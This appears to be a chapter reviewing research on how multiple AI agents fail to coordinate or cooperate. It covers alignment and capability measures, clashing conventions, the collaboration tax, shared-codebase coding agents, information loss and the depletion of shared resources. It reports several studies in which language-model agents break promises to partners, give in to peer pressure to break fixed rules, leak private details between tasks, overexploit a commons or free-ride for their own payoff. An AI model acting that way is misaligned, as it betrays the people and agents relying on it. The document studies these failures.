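This suggests a better test of a failure's cause than the definition of conflict. If the failure could still happen when the agents pool their payoffs, a convention or better communication may help. If pooling would rule the failure out, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the remedy has to change what the agents gain.

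The alignment score doesn't show this. It is much higher for the Battle of the Sexes than for the Stag Hunt, even though the two hunters agree on the best outcome and the two firms don't. The formula weights every outcome equally, so the outcomes in which one hunter gets 3 and the other gets nothing give the Stag Hunt a low score.

### Why aligning each agent with its principal is not enough

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly faithful and competent agents can still fail their principals, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gains very little. For example, a player could get 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 0.99 for mutual cooperation, 0.01 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Defecting gains an agent only 0.01 whatever the other does, but two perfect optimisers will both defect, so their principals get 0.01 each instead of 0.99. As the gain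 from defecting shrinks towards zero, the principals lose almost everything they could have had.

This game has a collective alignment of 0.29, almost the same as in the Stag Hunt, where the best outcome is an equilibrium. The score alone therefore does not show whether faithful agents can reach a good outcome.

Agents with nearly identical interests can fail just as badly. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the Traveller's Dilemma. Suppose an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner's agent to name a value in whole euros from 2 to 100. If the two figures match, the airline pays both owners that amount. Otherwise, it pays both the lower figure, plus 2 euros for the owner whose agent named it and minus 2 for the other. The owners' payments never differ by more than 4 euros, and both owners do far better when both claims are high. Collective alignment in this game is about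 0.92.

But if one agent claims 100, the other can get 101 by claiming 99. If one claims 99, the other can get 100 by claiming 98. Each agent has a reason to keep undercutting the other until both claim 2, the only equilibrium. Their owners then get 2 each instead of the 100 they could have had. If the airline accepts claims up to 1,000, collective alignment rises to 0.99, but the owners still get 2. As the number of possible claims grows, alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the whole range of possible payoffs.

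Both proofs assume that the agents play the equilibrium. The argument for claiming 2 takes as many steps as the argument for defecting in all hundred rounds, and Flood and Dresher's two players didn't defect in every round. Two agents that reason fewer steps ahead might claim something near 100 and serve their owners better. The theorems rule out a guarantee of success, but they don't show how often actual agents will fail.

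Suppose faithful agents cooperate perfectly, always reaching the outcome with the highest total payoff for themselves. That outcome will be on their principals' Pareto frontier, but it may not have the highest total for the principals. For example, suppose row's agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has its principal's preferences on a doubled scale. The agents' best total is then 10, with row defecting and column cooperating. This gives the principals 5 and 0, a total of 5, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each, a total of 6.

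Sourbut and colleagues track two kinds of alignment and two kinds of capability. Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, and collective alignment compares the agents' preferences with each other. An agent's individual capability is how close it comes to a best response. The agents' collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best total payoff they close, whether by promises, norms or other means. For example, suppose the equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 3. Two perfect optimisers who average 2 each close half the gap, so their collective capability is 0.5.

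The main theorem sets an upper limit on how far the principals fall short of their best possible total. The limit is the sum of terms for agents that don't share their principals' preferences, individual mistakes, poor cooperation and mismatched scales. A separate result shows that collective alignment limits the gap between the best total the game allows and an ideal in which every player gets its favourite payoff at once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ideal is 5 each, but the best that both can have is 3 each.

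Individual mistakes can matter far more in a group than for an agent on its own. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, perfect optimisers all get their ideal payoffs, while agents that fall only slightly short of their best responses may get almost the worst possible. Each of these agents does nearly as well as it can given the others' choices, but those choices keep its best possible payoff low. Testing each agent against fixed partners could therefore give them all high scores and fail to detect the danger.

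### Simulations and the problem of measurement

Sourbut and colleagues checked their results on randomly generated games with separate payoffs for agents and principals. The main experiment used games with about ten outcomes. They set three of the four measures to 0.9, varied the fourth from 0 to 1, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. When the other measures were high, collective alignment limited the principals' welfare. The general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became looser.

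The simulations involved no AI systems. A program picked outcomes whose total payoff for the agents matched the chosen capability scores, then computed what those outcomes were worth to the principals. A rise in welfare with capability is therefore partly built into the method. The experiment is better evidence about how the four measures combine than about how actual agents behave.

In a second experiment, the researchers estimated the measures from a limited sample of outcomes and payoffs, using 100 random games with between ten and 10,000 outcomes. Their estimates of alignment were much more accurate than their estimates of capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing the payoffs in the sampled outcomes, but estimating capability requires comparing what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved. Agents of fixed ability may never produce the better or worse outcomes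 needed for that comparison. For example, if two agents always earn a total of 4, an observer can't tell whether 4 is the most they could earn.

Measuring both agents' individual abilities and their ability to cooperate also requires observing them alone and together. Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that the observer sees both, and that no payoff is negative. Even then, their method gives only an upper limit on capability. For collective capability, the limit is the lowest total payoff observed divided by the highest. If a pair's observed total ranges from 4 to 5, its collective capability is at most 0.8.

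Measuring alignment is relatively easy only if the observer can see the payoffs, which is a strong assumption. A developer may have the reward function for agents trained by reinforcement learning, but an observer has to infer a language model's payoffs from its behaviour, which may reveal little about them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a payoff of 2 for mutual defection, for example, the players' choices are consistent with both complete agreement and complete opposition between their interests.

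### How rare complete opposition is

Robinson and Goforth catalogued the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two strategies and rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 combinations. Swapping the rows or columns of the payoff table doesn't change the game, so dividing by four leaves 144. Each ranking has only one exact reverse, so the players' rankings are completely opposed in just 6 of the 144 games. They are identical in another 6. In the remaining 132, the players agree on the order of some pairs of outcomes and disagree on others.

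These proportions don't measure how often agents meet each kind of game in practice, since people design some situations, such as chess matches, to be purely competitive. Rankings also leave out how strongly players prefer one outcome to another. Two players with opposite rankings may still both prefer a guaranteed compromise to a gamble between their best and worst outcomes, in which case both can gain by agreeing to it.

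Three or more agents can't all be completely opposed to one another. If A's preferences are the reverse of B's, and B's are the reverse of C's, then A and C want the same thing. Partial disagreement is limited too. We can measure agreement between two agents by the correlation between their payoffs across all outcomes, which is −1 for opposite preferences and 1 for identical ones. Among *n* agents, the average correlation over all pairs can't be lower than −1/(*n* − 1), which is −1 for two agents, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven.

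A single score for the whole group doesn't reveal how well smaller groups within it are aligned. In the three-player game Matching, collective alignment is 0 because the total payoff is always 1. Yet any two players score 0.13 as a pair, which is more than the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Computing the score for each pair as well therefore helps identify where an alliance might form.

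## Miscoordination: agents with the same goal that fail together

Agents with a collective alignment of 1 want exactly the same outcome, but they can still miscoordinate, meaning that they fall short of the best outcome they could reach together. Miscoordination is a matter of degree. If two hospital robots could deliver 100 parcels a day but deliver only 70 because they keep blocking each other, miscoordination reduces deliveries by 30 parcels a day.

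Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to arise mostly when one principal uses several agents for a single job. The principal may do this because the work has to happen in several places at once, because the job is too complex for one agent, or so that other agents can carry on if one breaks down.

### Clashing conventions

The two robots in the corridor can pass each other if both keep left or if both keep right. Each is a convention, one of several equally good ways to act that works only if everyone follows it. If one robot keeps left with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, they block each other with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

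Two robots that choose sides at random fail half the time. If both keep left 90 per cent of the time, they fail in 18 per cent of their meetings. But if one keeps left 90 per cent of the time and the other keeps right 90 per cent of the time, they fail in 82 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. These two would fail less often if they chose at random. Making each of them more consistent would increase their failures, and at 99 per cent they would fail in 98 per cent of their meetings.

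Hammond and colleagues tested this kind of clash with language models. They gave one copy of GPT-3.5, a model now several years old, extra training on American driving rules, which require drivers to move right to let an ambulance pass. They trained another copy on Indian rules, which require drivers to move left. A separate model described simulated road scenes in words, and each copy then chose a manoeuvre as an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies without the extra training blocked it in 2 of 40.

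Two agents would fail at a similar rate if each followed its own country's rule about 87 per cent of the time. However, the experiment compared the mixed pair with untrained models, not with two models trained on the same country's rules, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the clash and how much from the extra training itself. Hammond and colleagues also caution that real cars have complex sensors and continuous controls. The experiment shows how clashing rules can cause failures, but doesn't estimate how often they would on real roads.

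### Strategies that need the right partner

A developer who trains an agent for a two-player constant-sum game doesn't need to know whom it will face. In matching pennies, an agent that chooses heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. In any constant-sum game between two players, an agent that plays its part of a Nash equilibrium gets at least its equilibrium payoff on average. If its opponent switches to another strategy, the switch can't raise the opponent's payoff, by the definition of an equilibrium. Since the two payoffs always add up to the same total, the switch can't lower the agent's payoff either.

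In the corridor, that last step fails. Both robots keeping left is an equilibrium, but if one switches to the right, both lose. A robot that trains only with copies of itself may learn to keep left and never get stuck. Another developer's robot may learn to keep right just as successfully in the same way, and the two will block each other every time they meet. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose a side gets past half the time whatever its partner does, and no other strategy guarantees a higher success rate.

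The problem grows quickly with the number of conventions. If a job involves ten choices between two options, such as left or right, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Two agents that each pick a combination at random have one chance in 1,024 of agreeing on all ten.

Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. In a version of a standard puzzle, two robots from different makers must choose the same loading bay out of ten. Nine bays are equally good, and meeting at any of them is worth 1. The tenth has a red door and is slightly less convenient, so meeting there is worth 0.9. A robot that trains with copies of itself will settle on one of the nine, because they score highest. Two such robots from different makers then have one chance in nine of choosing the same bay, so they score 0.11 on average. A robot that allows for its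 partner being a stranger will go to the red door, because others can predict that choice. It scores slightly less in training, but gets 0.9 with a stranger that reasons the same way.

### Learning with a partner who is also learning

Two robots that meet often can develop a convention. Suppose each repeats its last choice after a successful pass and picks a side at random after getting stuck. They have an even chance of settling at each meeting, so the chance that they are still stuck at the fifth is 1 in 32. But this depends on meeting the same partner again. In a hospital with 200 robots, one robot may have settled on left with its first partner and right with its second, which leaves it with no convention to follow when it meets a third.

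A convention for the whole group solves this. Designers can impose one, as legislators did for roads, or it can emerge over time. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning agents established conventions and later switched between them, even giving up some of their reward when coordination required it.

Agents that learn as a team also face the credit assignment problem. When they share one reward, an agent can't easily tell whose actions raised or lowered it. Suppose five delivery robots each see only the day's total. One tries a shortcut that gains a delivery, and on the same day another tries a route that loses three. The total falls by two, so the first robot may learn to drop a shortcut that worked. On another day, another robot's good route might hide its own bad one. A designer can reduce the problem by estimating what the total would have been if one robot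 had kept to its old route, but this requires a good simulator or many more days of data.

### One announces, the others follow

Communication seems to remove most of these difficulties. If the robots have radios, one can announce that it will keep left. Because they share a goal, the other has good reason to believe the announcement and act on it. The same argument applies to a thousand agents. Hammond and colleagues conclude that research on miscoordination should focus on situations where agents can't communicate freely, for example because they have only a split second, the information is too complex, or some of it is private.

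The argument assumes that one agent leads. If both robots speak at once and name different sides, they still haven't agreed on a side. A rule that the robot with the lower serial number decides would solve this, but only if both makers had adopted it, and that rule is itself a convention. The argument also assumes that the agents know they need to coordinate. An agent that doesn't know another agent is working on the same file has no reason to announce anything.

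Agents also need to use words with the same meaning. When two robots face each other, the left-hand wall for one is the right-hand wall for the other, so "I'll take the left wall" may cause the collision it was meant to prevent. Engineers of multi-agent systems faced such problems long before language models existed. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) point out in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that these problems now arise differently, because designers describe agents' roles in ordinary language and leave the rules of communication implicit.

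Finally, the leader must know enough to announce a good choice, and the followers must do what they agreed to. Whether agents meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested pairs of agents that shared a goal and could talk at length. They chose puzzles that one model could usually solve alone and split each into two partial views, neither of which was enough to solve it. In one maze task, each agent saw a grid with about half the squares masked, and the two grids together showed the whole maze.

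In the solo condition, one model sees the whole puzzle, answers, and gets one chance to revise its answer. In the paired condition, two copies of the same model get one view each and exchange messages until one of them ends the conversation, or until they reach 50 exchanges. A program scores the answer from 0 to 1. For a maze, the score is the length of the valid part of the route divided by the length of the best route. The collaboration tax is the difference between the two average scores over 50 runs:

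tax = *s*(solo) − *s*(pair)

Sun and colleagues also divide the tax by the solo score to get the share of solo performance that a model loses. A model that scores 0.8 alone and 0.6 as a pair has a tax of 0.2, which is 25 per cent of its solo score.

They used 32 tasks and 11 models from seven providers. The models ranged from small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks were of three kinds: finding routes through space, answering questions about networks such as family trees, and satisfying constraints, as in a schedule or seating plan.

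| Task family | Average score, one agent | Average score, two agents | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraints | 0.87 | 0.74 | 15% |

(The last column averages the losses of individual models and tasks, so it differs slightly from what the average scores would give.)

Overall, models lost 28 per cent of their solo performance when working in pairs. Every model lost the most on the spatial tasks and the least on the constraint tasks. The weakest models lost about half, while GPT-5 fell only from 0.99 to 0.93.

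To test whether the two partial views are simply hard to combine, Sun and colleagues gave both to one agent. Its score fell by no more than 0.05 compared with seeing the whole puzzle. Between 80 and 86 per cent of the loss appeared only when two agents had to combine the views in conversation. This result bears on the argument about announcing and following. It suggests that two agents would have done nearly as well as one if the first had copied its view into a message and the second had solved the puzzle and announced the answer.

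To find out what went wrong instead, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failures. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and sorted these into four stages of a conversation, each of which they illustrate with a transcript:

1. Grounding means that every claim comes from something one of the agents can see. In a street-map task, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and reported walls in the wrong places. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two planned their route around them.
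2. Querying means asking the partner for missing facts. In a logic puzzle, two GPT-4o mini agents took turns announcing clues without asking each other a single specific question. They filled in 1 of 12 cells correctly.
3. Integration means putting both views together before committing to an answer. In a maze, two DeepSeek V4 Pro agents agreed on the first step, and one of them then ended the conversation. It had lasted four messages.
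4. Re-derivation means that the agent that receives an answer works it out again. In another maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that same square, and ended the conversation in the same message. Its partner had no chance to object.

Another language model then checked every paired run for each of these faults. On a sample of 100 runs, its judgments agreed fairly well with the majority view of four human experts, though less so for re-derivation. Two-thirds of the failed runs had at least two of the faults, and about one in eight had none. The counts alone show only that the faults tend to occur together, although Sun and colleagues call the sequence a cascade, which suggests that earlier faults cause later ones.

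An experiment that changed the agents' instructions gives better evidence about causes. Sun and colleagues told the agents to cite a source for every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the partner's answer before ending the conversation. These four instructions recovered about 38 per cent of the loss (±14 percentage points). The conversations also took fewer turns, although the messages were longer. On spatial tasks, almost the whole gain disappeared without the instruction to recompute. New instructions don't change what a model has learned, so at least the recovered part of the loss came from how the agents conducted their conversations.

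Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 nano with three stronger models. Two GPT-5 agents averaged 0.93 and two GPT-4.1 nano agents averaged 0.35. Pairs with one of each averaged 0.76 when GPT-4.1 nano opened the conversation and 0.71 when GPT-5 did. Both mixed scores are above 0.64, the midpoint between the matched pairs, so the stronger agent partly compensated for the weaker one, but mixed pairs still did much worse than two GPT-5 agents.

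In two cases, both on constraint tasks, pairs outperformed the single agent. One used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sun and colleagues prove that the tax can't be negative if the solo agent is optimal, because one agent with the whole puzzle could in principle work through both sides of the conversation and give whatever answer the pair would have given. These two results don't contradict the theorem, because real models are not optimal and may reason differently in a conversation than they do alone.

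The 28 per cent figure applies to teams of two solving generated puzzles. Sun and colleagues also picked tasks with several ways to describe the same thing, such as different ways to number the squares of a grid, because partners could misunderstand each other's descriptions. The limit on conversation length had little effect, since the loss was still 27 per cent when they excluded the runs that reached it.

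### Coding agents that share a program

Software development is closer to the work that companies give to agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) assigned two agents different features to add to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. They had written a joint solution for every set of features beforehand, so every combination was possible.

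Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25 per cent of the 652 tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that had to write both features. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The easiest tasks needed little coordination, and even the single agent usually failed on the hardest.

Messages made the agents less likely to edit the same lines in incompatible ways, but did not raise the success rate. Changes can merge cleanly and still not work together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent writes a look-up function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, which stores data differently.

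Khatua and colleagues trace the failures to three causes. Agents sent vague, late or inaccurate messages, held wrong beliefs about what their partner was doing, and broke their promises. The broken promises are the hardest finding to reconcile with the argument that one agent can announce and the others follow. That argument shows that agents with a common goal have no motive to break an agreement, but these agents broke theirs anyway. Even with an incentive to keep a promise, an agent can fail to keep it if it loses track of the promise while it works. Only rarely did pairs coordinate well, by dividing up roles or parts of the code or by negotiating a plan.

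Mediratta and colleagues tested a harder situation, in which the agents work for different developers and, by default, don't know about each other. Each agent is responsible only for its own developer's request, so the agents' goals are only approximately the same, but one version of the program can satisfy both developers. In 85 of the test's 155 pairs of requests, both requests require changes to the same code, and those changes clash unless someone reconciles them. In the other 70, the two pieces of code must use the same interface, as with the list and the dictionary.

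This study used Claude Opus 4.8, a more recent model than those in the other two studies. One agent that received both requests satisfied both in 62 per cent of the clashing pairs, while two agents that were unaware of each other did so in 16 per cent. For the pairs that needed a shared interface, the figures were 86 and 57 per cent. Most agents passed the tests for their own request, so the pairs usually failed because the two agents' code did not work together.

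Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference. A message channel recovered only a small part of the loss and made the work more expensive. The agents usually wrote about the right things, such as the code they shared, but they often read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then built something else.

Agents did better when they took turns, succeeding in around half of their attempts. This is close to announcing and following, because the second agent can read the first one's finished code instead of relying on a promise about it. However, Mediratta and colleagues note that in a project with 100 agents, each one would have to wait for 99 others.

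### Information lost in larger groups

When more than two agents work together, they have to pass information along, and some of it may never reach the agent that needs it. *AgentCollabBench* describes three agents preparing a software release. The first passes on the name of a verified version, the second names a different version, and the third writes a release file with the second agent's version. The file is complete and valid, so an ordinary check of it would not reveal that the verified version is missing.

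To detect such losses, the benchmark's 900 tasks plant information in a group and track what happens to it. The researchers tested four models, all of them small or several generations old, on four measures:

- When other agents pressed an agent to break a fixed rule, it did so in between 0.9 and 10.1 per cent of its turns, depending on the model.
- Between 17.7 and 40.3 per cent of later responses relied on a false statement that the researchers had given to one agent.
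- Between 2.6 and 4.9 per cent of private details from one task turned up in the next.
- A marked piece of text that should have reached the last agent covered between 63 and 94 per cent of the distance on average.

How far the text travelled depended on which agents could talk to each other. With GPT-4.1 mini, it travelled nearly the whole way when agents could reach each other directly, but only half when separate branches of the group fed into one agent. Handovers in these merging groups lost the text 1.6 to 5 times as often as those in a simple chain. An agent that combines several reports tends to drop what only one of them contains. The pattern of connections accounted for 7 to 40 per cent of the variation in how well the text survived. But the researchers wrote each task for a particular pattern, so part of that effect may come from the tasks. They also didn't test how much the losses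 harmed the final work.

Groups can also have all the information they need and still abandon a right answer during discussion. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 discussions in which groups of mostly open-weight models ended with a wrong answer to a question on medicine, finance, programming or another subject. In about 95 per cent of them, the group failed to correct an error, though that figure alone is not very informative, since any group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct something.

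Their comparison with 500 successful discussions is more useful. Of these, 91 per cent also contained at least one error, and 35 per cent contained mistakes in reasoning, the same share as in the failures. But the agents agreed too early in 71 per cent of the failed discussions, compared with 20 per cent of the successful ones. Many of the failures developed in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

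Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning mistakes, but they more often suppressed correct answers held by a minority. On two sets of questions that required facts from several documents, letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 per cent.

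## Conflict over shared resources and public goods

When agents share a goal, they fail because of misunderstandings, incompatible habits or lost information. When their goals only partly agree, they can fail even if each agent understands the situation perfectly and chooses what is best for itself. The result counts as conflict if it is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another possible outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Whether such an outcome exists can depend on which alternatives we allow.

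### A traffic jam as a test of the definition

The two self-driving cars in the example from Sourbut and colleagues have these payoffs:

| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Both cars take the autobahn. Any other outcome in the table that is better for one car is worse for the other, so on a single trip the traffic jam doesn't count as conflict.

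If the cars make the trip every day, they can average 4 each by taking turns on the autobahn, so the daily jam does count as conflict, even though the roads, the payoffs and the cars' behaviour are the same as before. The cars could do slightly better than 3 even without agreeing on turns. If each independently took the beachfront on one trip in five, it would average 0.64 × 3 + 0.16 × 6 + 0.16 × 2 = 3.2. But a car whose partner did this could average 3.6 by always taking the autobahn, so selfish cars would not keep it up.

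Anyone who calls an outcome conflict should therefore say whether the agents could have taken turns, drawn lots or paid each other. The jam is a failure by the total-payoff standard even on a single trip. However, taking turns is no better by that standard than sending the same car to the beachfront every day, because the total is 8 either way.

### Paying for something everyone uses

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they paid for it. Suppose four firms' agents each have 10 units of budget and can put any part of it into a shared fraud filter. Every unit paid in produces benefits worth 1.6 units, which the four firms share equally. If agent *i* contributes *c*ᵢ, its payoff is

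10 − *c*ᵢ + 1.6 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄) / 4

A unit costs the contributor 1 and returns 1.6/4 = 0.4, so the contributor loses 0.6. The other three agents gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 together, so the group gains 0.6. If every agent contributes either everything or nothing, the payoffs are:

| Agents that contribute | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
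| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

An agent gains 6 by keeping its units, however many others contribute. If the other three contribute, for example, it gets 22 instead of 16. All four agents therefore keep their units and get 10 each instead of 16, a total loss of 24.

By the Pareto standard, this game becomes a conflict only when a third agent stops contributing. With one free rider, that agent gets 22, and with two, each gets 18. In both cases, any change that helped the contributors would leave a free rider worse off. With three free riders, all four agents would be better off if everyone contributed. Yet when two agents free-ride, the two contributors end up with 8 each, less than if nobody had contributed. The definition therefore covers waste that all the agents have a reason to end but misses this kind of exploitation.

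The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 but below the number of agents. If each contributed unit produced 5 units of benefit, split equally among the four firms, the contributor would get back 1.25 units, and even selfish firms would contribute everything.

### Using up a commons

The five pumping agents from the farming valley face a related problem, but theirs develops over time. A commons is a resource that many can draw on and that renews itself if they leave enough of it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent.

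Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the group must catch 30 tons the next month instead of 50. If all five share this cut equally, each gives up 4 tons. The agent that overfished is still 6 tons ahead, the other four are each 4 tons behind, and the group has lost 10 tons.

If all five agents keep taking 10 tons each, the lake's stock falls from 80 tons to 60 and then to 20, and they empty the lake in the fourth month. The same catch was sustainable until the overfishing reduced the stock. Besides following a fixed rule, the agents therefore need to notice the damage and agree on who will make up for it.

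One agent's overuse can also lead others to take more. If the other four take 10 tons each, an agent that takes the remaining 60 gets nothing afterwards, whereas 10 tons a month would have given it 120 over a year. Even a selfish agent should then hold back. But if it expects the others to empty the lake, it does better to take what it can, because they will catch any fish it leaves. Hammond and colleagues describe a cascade in which agents respond to overuse by taking more themselves, which speeds up the collapse.

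*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two accounts of what happens to shared resources. In Gordon's 1954 model of a fishery and Hardin's 1968 essay on the commons, depletion is the rational outcome. Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can preserve shared resources by monitoring use and punishing violations in proportion to their seriousness. In mathematical models of renewable resources, the outcome often depends on how much users value the future.

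### What GovSim found in 2024

In GovSim, all five agents run on the same language model. They choose their catches privately, the simulation reveals how much each agent took, and the agents then talk freely before the next month. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons and the resource collapses permanently.

Piatti and colleagues used the same arithmetic in three scenarios. In the first, the agents fish in a lake. In the second, they are shepherds who decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the third, they own factories, and each pallet of goods they produce pollutes 1 per cent of a shared river. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model, so each model had 15 runs. These are some of the results:

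| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average harvest per agent (120 if sustained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The best survival rate was just under 54 per cent, or 8 successful runs out of 15. Most of the other models never lasted a full year. All the models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the experiments on why the groups failed are still useful.

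The weakest models typically emptied the resource in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units when it could have had 120. That is a poor result even for a selfish agent, so selfishness alone doesn't explain these runs, though they count as conflict by the definition. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest without a group discussion, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer in the simulation.

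Adding one sentence to each agent's memory raised average survival by four months. The sentence warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues base it on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents a number they would otherwise have had to calculate, so the gain may owe as much to having that number as to moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reruns GovSim to test coordination methods, leaves the sentence out because it supplies reasoning that the methods themselves should produce.

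Communication also helped. In the four models with a survival rate above 10 per cent, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they couldn't talk. More than half of the agents' discussion was negotiation, and they usually settled on limits at or below the sustainable level. They made excuses or imposed punishments in only about 1 per cent of their messages, although punishment was important in the communities Ostrom studied.

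These agreements were fragile. In a further test with GPT-4o, four agents had three months to agree on how to share the resource. A fifth then joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the average harvest from 66 units to about 35. In some runs the newcomer took a large amount at first, then cut back after the others objected.

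### Do reasoning models cooperate more?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a public-goods game to compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They found signs that the reasoning models did worse. If the agents in GovSim failed mainly because they didn't think ahead, better reasoning should have helped.

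Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could contribute any number to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With seven agents sharing the pool, a contributor got back only 0.23 of each token. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The instructions described the rules but gave the agents no goal.

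The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. Agents based on Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, contributed the most, about as much as people did in the experiment on which the researchers had based the game. Agents based on o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed the least, and 69 per cent of their contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. Some of these agents explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff.

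The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, developer and training. o3-mini, which can run at three levels of reasoning effort, showed the opposite pattern. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest, although the researchers could afford only one run at the highest level. At the middle level, none of its agents free-rode.

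*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six newer models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game. When the agents played each game only once, all the models defected throughout, with or without reasoning, so the difference that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had found between reasoning and ordinary models did not appear. However, Tewolde and colleagues told the agents to pursue their own payoffs, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a game played once. The result shows that the models can follow a selfish instruction, but not what they would do without one.

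Capable models can also withhold help when they would lose nothing by giving it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others, and instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Sharing information carried no penalty. Groups based on o3 achieved 17 per cent of what perfect play would have, while groups based on the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent.

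To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached only 15 per cent, so the main problem was that its agents didn't send what others needed. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, another capable model, reached 79 per cent without any automation, and across the eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to performance. Because the agents had instructions to pursue the same goal, this failure is closer to miscoordination than to conflict, but it is further evidence that better reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation.

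Reasoning may simply help an agent work out what is in its own interest. In a public-goods game played once, an agent does better by keeping its units, so a model that reasons well about its own payoff will free-ride. In a renewable commons, restraint can benefit even a selfish agent, so better reasoning should help preserve the resource.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested newer models in the second kind of situation. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 managed electricity for households that shared an energy reserve. Each agent was told to keep its own household supplied. It could store energy, contribute to the reserve, reduce its household's demand or draw on the reserve, but it couldn't communicate with the others or see what they had contributed or taken. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, so draining it below that level slowed its recovery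 and left the agents less to draw on later.

All three models preserved the reserve when the households' demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent higher than that rate, all three overdrew it. Over the first 12 rounds, they requested on average 1.21 times as much as the reserve could replace, and it fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7. The agents then had to rely more on fallback energy, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

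The researchers also calculated what ideal decision-makers would do under the same rules. A planner serving the whole group would preserve the reserve. Four selfish users would also preserve it if each valued supply in the next round at 95 per cent of supply now. The agents behaved like selfish users who cared much less about the future.

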